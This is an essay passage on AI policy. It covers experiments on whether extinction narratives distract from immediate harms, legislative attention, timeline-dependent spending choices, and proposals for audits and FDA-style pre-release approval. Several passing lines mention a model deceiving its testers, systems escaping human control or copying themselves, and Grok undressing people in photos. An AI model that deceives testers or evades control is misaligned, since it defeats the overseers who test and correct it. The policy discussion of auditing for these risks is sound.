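Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the distraction argument. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned each person to read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in content.

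Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If the distraction argument is right, people who had read about extinction should give lower ratings to harms such as bias and job loss than people who had read nothing.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Effect in the June repeat |
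|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers corrected for this. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant, and it goes against the distraction argument. The drop of 0.42 supports the argument but only just missed significance. It did not reappear in June with a larger sample, although in June each person rated every harm instead of one, which may have kept the immediate harms in people's minds.

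The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not quickly make people care less about bias or fraud. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of such coverage, because the experiments measured opinions after only five headlines.

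Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that warnings of extinction have not mobilized the public for long. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. Campaigners who want the public to support preparation for AGI may therefore do better by talking about present harm.

#### Money and laws

The experiments can't show what happens to budgets or legislation. Although a voter can worry about two problems at once, a committee has to divide its time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the study leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

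Bender and Hanna do offer some evidence about legislators. The US Senate held nine forums on AI in 2023, and one was entirely about catastrophic risk. That is a modest share, and other forums dealt with jobs, elections and privacy. Maréchal adds that donors worried about extinction are paying for election campaigns, fellowships and think tanks in Washington. These donations could matter more than the forum, but she gives no figures.

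A falling share of attention would not prove harm either. Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, 90 of them on present harms. Because of warnings about AGI, it then spends 150 hours, 50 of them on AGI. The share for present harms has fallen from 90% to 67%, but the time has risen from 90 hours to 100. If the total had stayed at 100 hours, spending 50 on AGI would have cut the time for present harms from 90 hours to 50. Settling the question would require comparing grants and bills before and after the warnings of 2023 and estimating what the totals would otherwise have been, which nobody appears to have done.

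AI researchers are worried about a wide range of harms. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was 86% for the spread of false information such as deepfakes, 79% for manipulation of public opinion, 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian rulers controlling their people, and 71% for worsening inequality. None of these top five scenarios requires AGI. More than half of the respondents gave one of those two answers for six of the eleven scenarios, and more than 30% did so for every scenario. But respondents could mark as many scenarios as they liked, so the answers do not show which problem they would address first.

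### Which decisions depend on a timeline

Many decisions about AI are the same whether AGI arrives in 2029 or never. Police should check a suspect's alibi before making an arrest based on a facial recognition match. Courts have to decide whether a chatbot's maker is liable for a death. A public record of AI accidents is useful as long as people use AI.

Other decisions depend heavily on when AGI will arrive. A ten-year program to train safety researchers is worthwhile if AGI is 25 years away but will finish too late if it is four years away. A country that expects AGI soon has more reason to create emergency powers now, before it knows exactly what they should cover.

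Legislators can avoid some of these choices by writing rules that take effect when AI reaches a certain ability, rather than in a certain year. A law might require outside inspectors at any company where AI does 90% of the research. The law would cost little until a company reached that point, so supporters would not need to agree on when that will happen. But somebody would still have to train the inspectors in advance.

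Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures, each costing 10 units. Outside audits of AI systems would prevent 30 units of damage no matter when AGI arrives. An emergency system for shutting down data centers would prevent 150 units if AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and none otherwise.

| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Expected saving from audits | Expected saving from shutdown system | Better choice |
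|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Smith) | 30 | 7.5 | Audits |
| 10% | 30 | 15 | Audits |
| 20% | 30 | 30 | Equal |
| 25% (Jones) | 30 | 37.5 | Shutdown system |

Smith and Jones, the invented forecasters who share a median of 2040, would choose differently. At 10%, the shutdown system is still worth more than it costs, so a government with 20 units to spend should buy both the shutdown system and the audits. Below about 7%, the government should buy only the audits.

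The result changes if audits also help when AGI comes early, for instance because auditors notice a model deceiving its testers. If that prevents another 40 units of damage in the early case, audits are worth 40 units at Jones's 25%, slightly more than the shutdown system. The government should then choose the shutdown system only if the chance of early AGI exceeds 27%. A measure that works at any date is therefore often the best first choice even for someone who thinks AGI may be close, though not for someone who is nearly sure of it.

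### Audits and proof of safety before release

Outside audits have already exposed bias in AI systems. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A follow-up the next year found that all three companies had reduced their errors. Brauner and Chan want independent auditors to look for this kind of bias and for signs that a system could escape human control or copy itself.

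Hinton made a stronger proposal in October 2026, that developers should have to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must do with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported the idea in English. According to 虎嗅网, Hinton had heard it discussed at a closed briefing for US senators. Companies now mostly release a model and fix it after something goes wrong, so the rest of society has to show that it is dangerous. Hinton does not want AI development to stop, but he guesses that there may be only a year or two before the situation gets much worse.

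Requiring approval before release would prevent some present harms. A tester could have found within minutes that Grok would undress people in photographs. The requirement would do less to prevent wrongful arrests, which depend on what detectives do with a match. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects to approval before release because it examines how a system performs on tests instead of what the system does once people use it. Drug regulators partly solve this problem by collecting reports of side effects after approval, and an AI regulator could require incident reports.

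The rule also has a gap when applied to AGI. An intelligence explosion would begin with models that a company uses for its own research, perhaps long before it sells them. A regulator who saw only finished products would act too late, so the rule would also have to cover internal use.

Gebru's work suggests another difficulty. A drug company tests a drug for a particular disease, but a general chatbot has no defined task, and she argues that a system without one can never be safe. Her example is Whisper, an OpenAI program that doctors use to transcribe their notes. It turned a remark about someone's necklace into a sentence about a man with a "terror knife" who had killed people. If regulators took proof of safety literally, they might approve a program that only transcribes or only reads scans, and refuse one that does everything. Gebru would welcome that result, but the largest AI companies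 would not.

#### Cost, delay and the advantage to large firms

Hinton himself puts the cost of satisfying the FDA at about a billion dollars, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, so they would take in a billion dollars in less than four days. A company with $50 million in annual revenue would need 20 years. Testing an AI model might cost far less than testing a drug, but any large fixed cost favors the biggest firms.

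Exempting small or weak models would reduce this advantage. The exemption would suit people who worry mainly about AGI, since only the most powerful models would need approval. But people can use weaker models to make deepfakes or reject tenants, so the exemption would leave out much of the harm that concerns Bender and Hanna.

Delay is a serious objection too. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a model that waited a year for approval could do tasks only a tenth as long as the newest systems could. Patients and scientists would lose a year of its help. Hinton compares unregulated AI to a fast car with no steering wheel, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026). The comparison is a fair reply to people who reject all rules, but waiting for approval does slow a company down.

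Demis Hassabis has proposed a quicker version, in which developers would give their models to an industry-funded standards body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes critics who expect conflicts of interest and call the plan self-serving. The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception, but not for discrimination or false arrests. A testing body that could address both present harm and the risks of AGI might therefore, in practice, address only the risks of AGI.

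The heads of the leading laboratories now agree that outsiders should test the most advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Trump administration has resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" because it fears slowing American companies competing with China. But it improvised rules for particular models twice in the summer of 2026 because it was concerned about hacking.

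### Certain harm now against larger harm later

People in both camps could support audits and incident reports and still disagree about how to spend the next million dollars. Suppose a government could either save 1,000 people for certain or reduce the chance that AI kills everyone from 1% to 0.99%. With eight billion people alive, the reduction would save 800,000 lives on average. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, defends this kind of reasoning, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

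Critics can answer that nobody knows how much the program would reduce the risk. If the reduction were one in a hundred million, the program would save only 80 lives on average, and nobody could measure the difference between the two cases. The results of a program against wrongful arrests are visible within a few years, but humanity's survival in a given year doesn't show whether a program against extinction had any effect.

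Estimates of very large future populations make the problem worse. Bender mocks an estimate that 10^58 people could live in the future. If all those lives counted, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^48 would be worth ten billion lives, more than everyone alive today, and people could claim that much for almost any scheme. People who want to prepare for AGI have a stronger case when they count only those now living and can explain how a measure would reduce the danger.

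Part of this dispute is about facts. Bender thinks artificial superintelligence will never exist, so for her the expected benefit of preparing for it is zero. Someone who gives it even a 5% chance within ten years will calculate a very different benefit.

The rest of the disagreement is about what society owes to whom. A state that has jailed an innocent woman owes her compensation, even if the same money could save more people elsewhere. Yet every year health ministries weigh certain benefits against uncertain ones when they divide money between patients who are already ill and vaccines for a pandemic that may never come.
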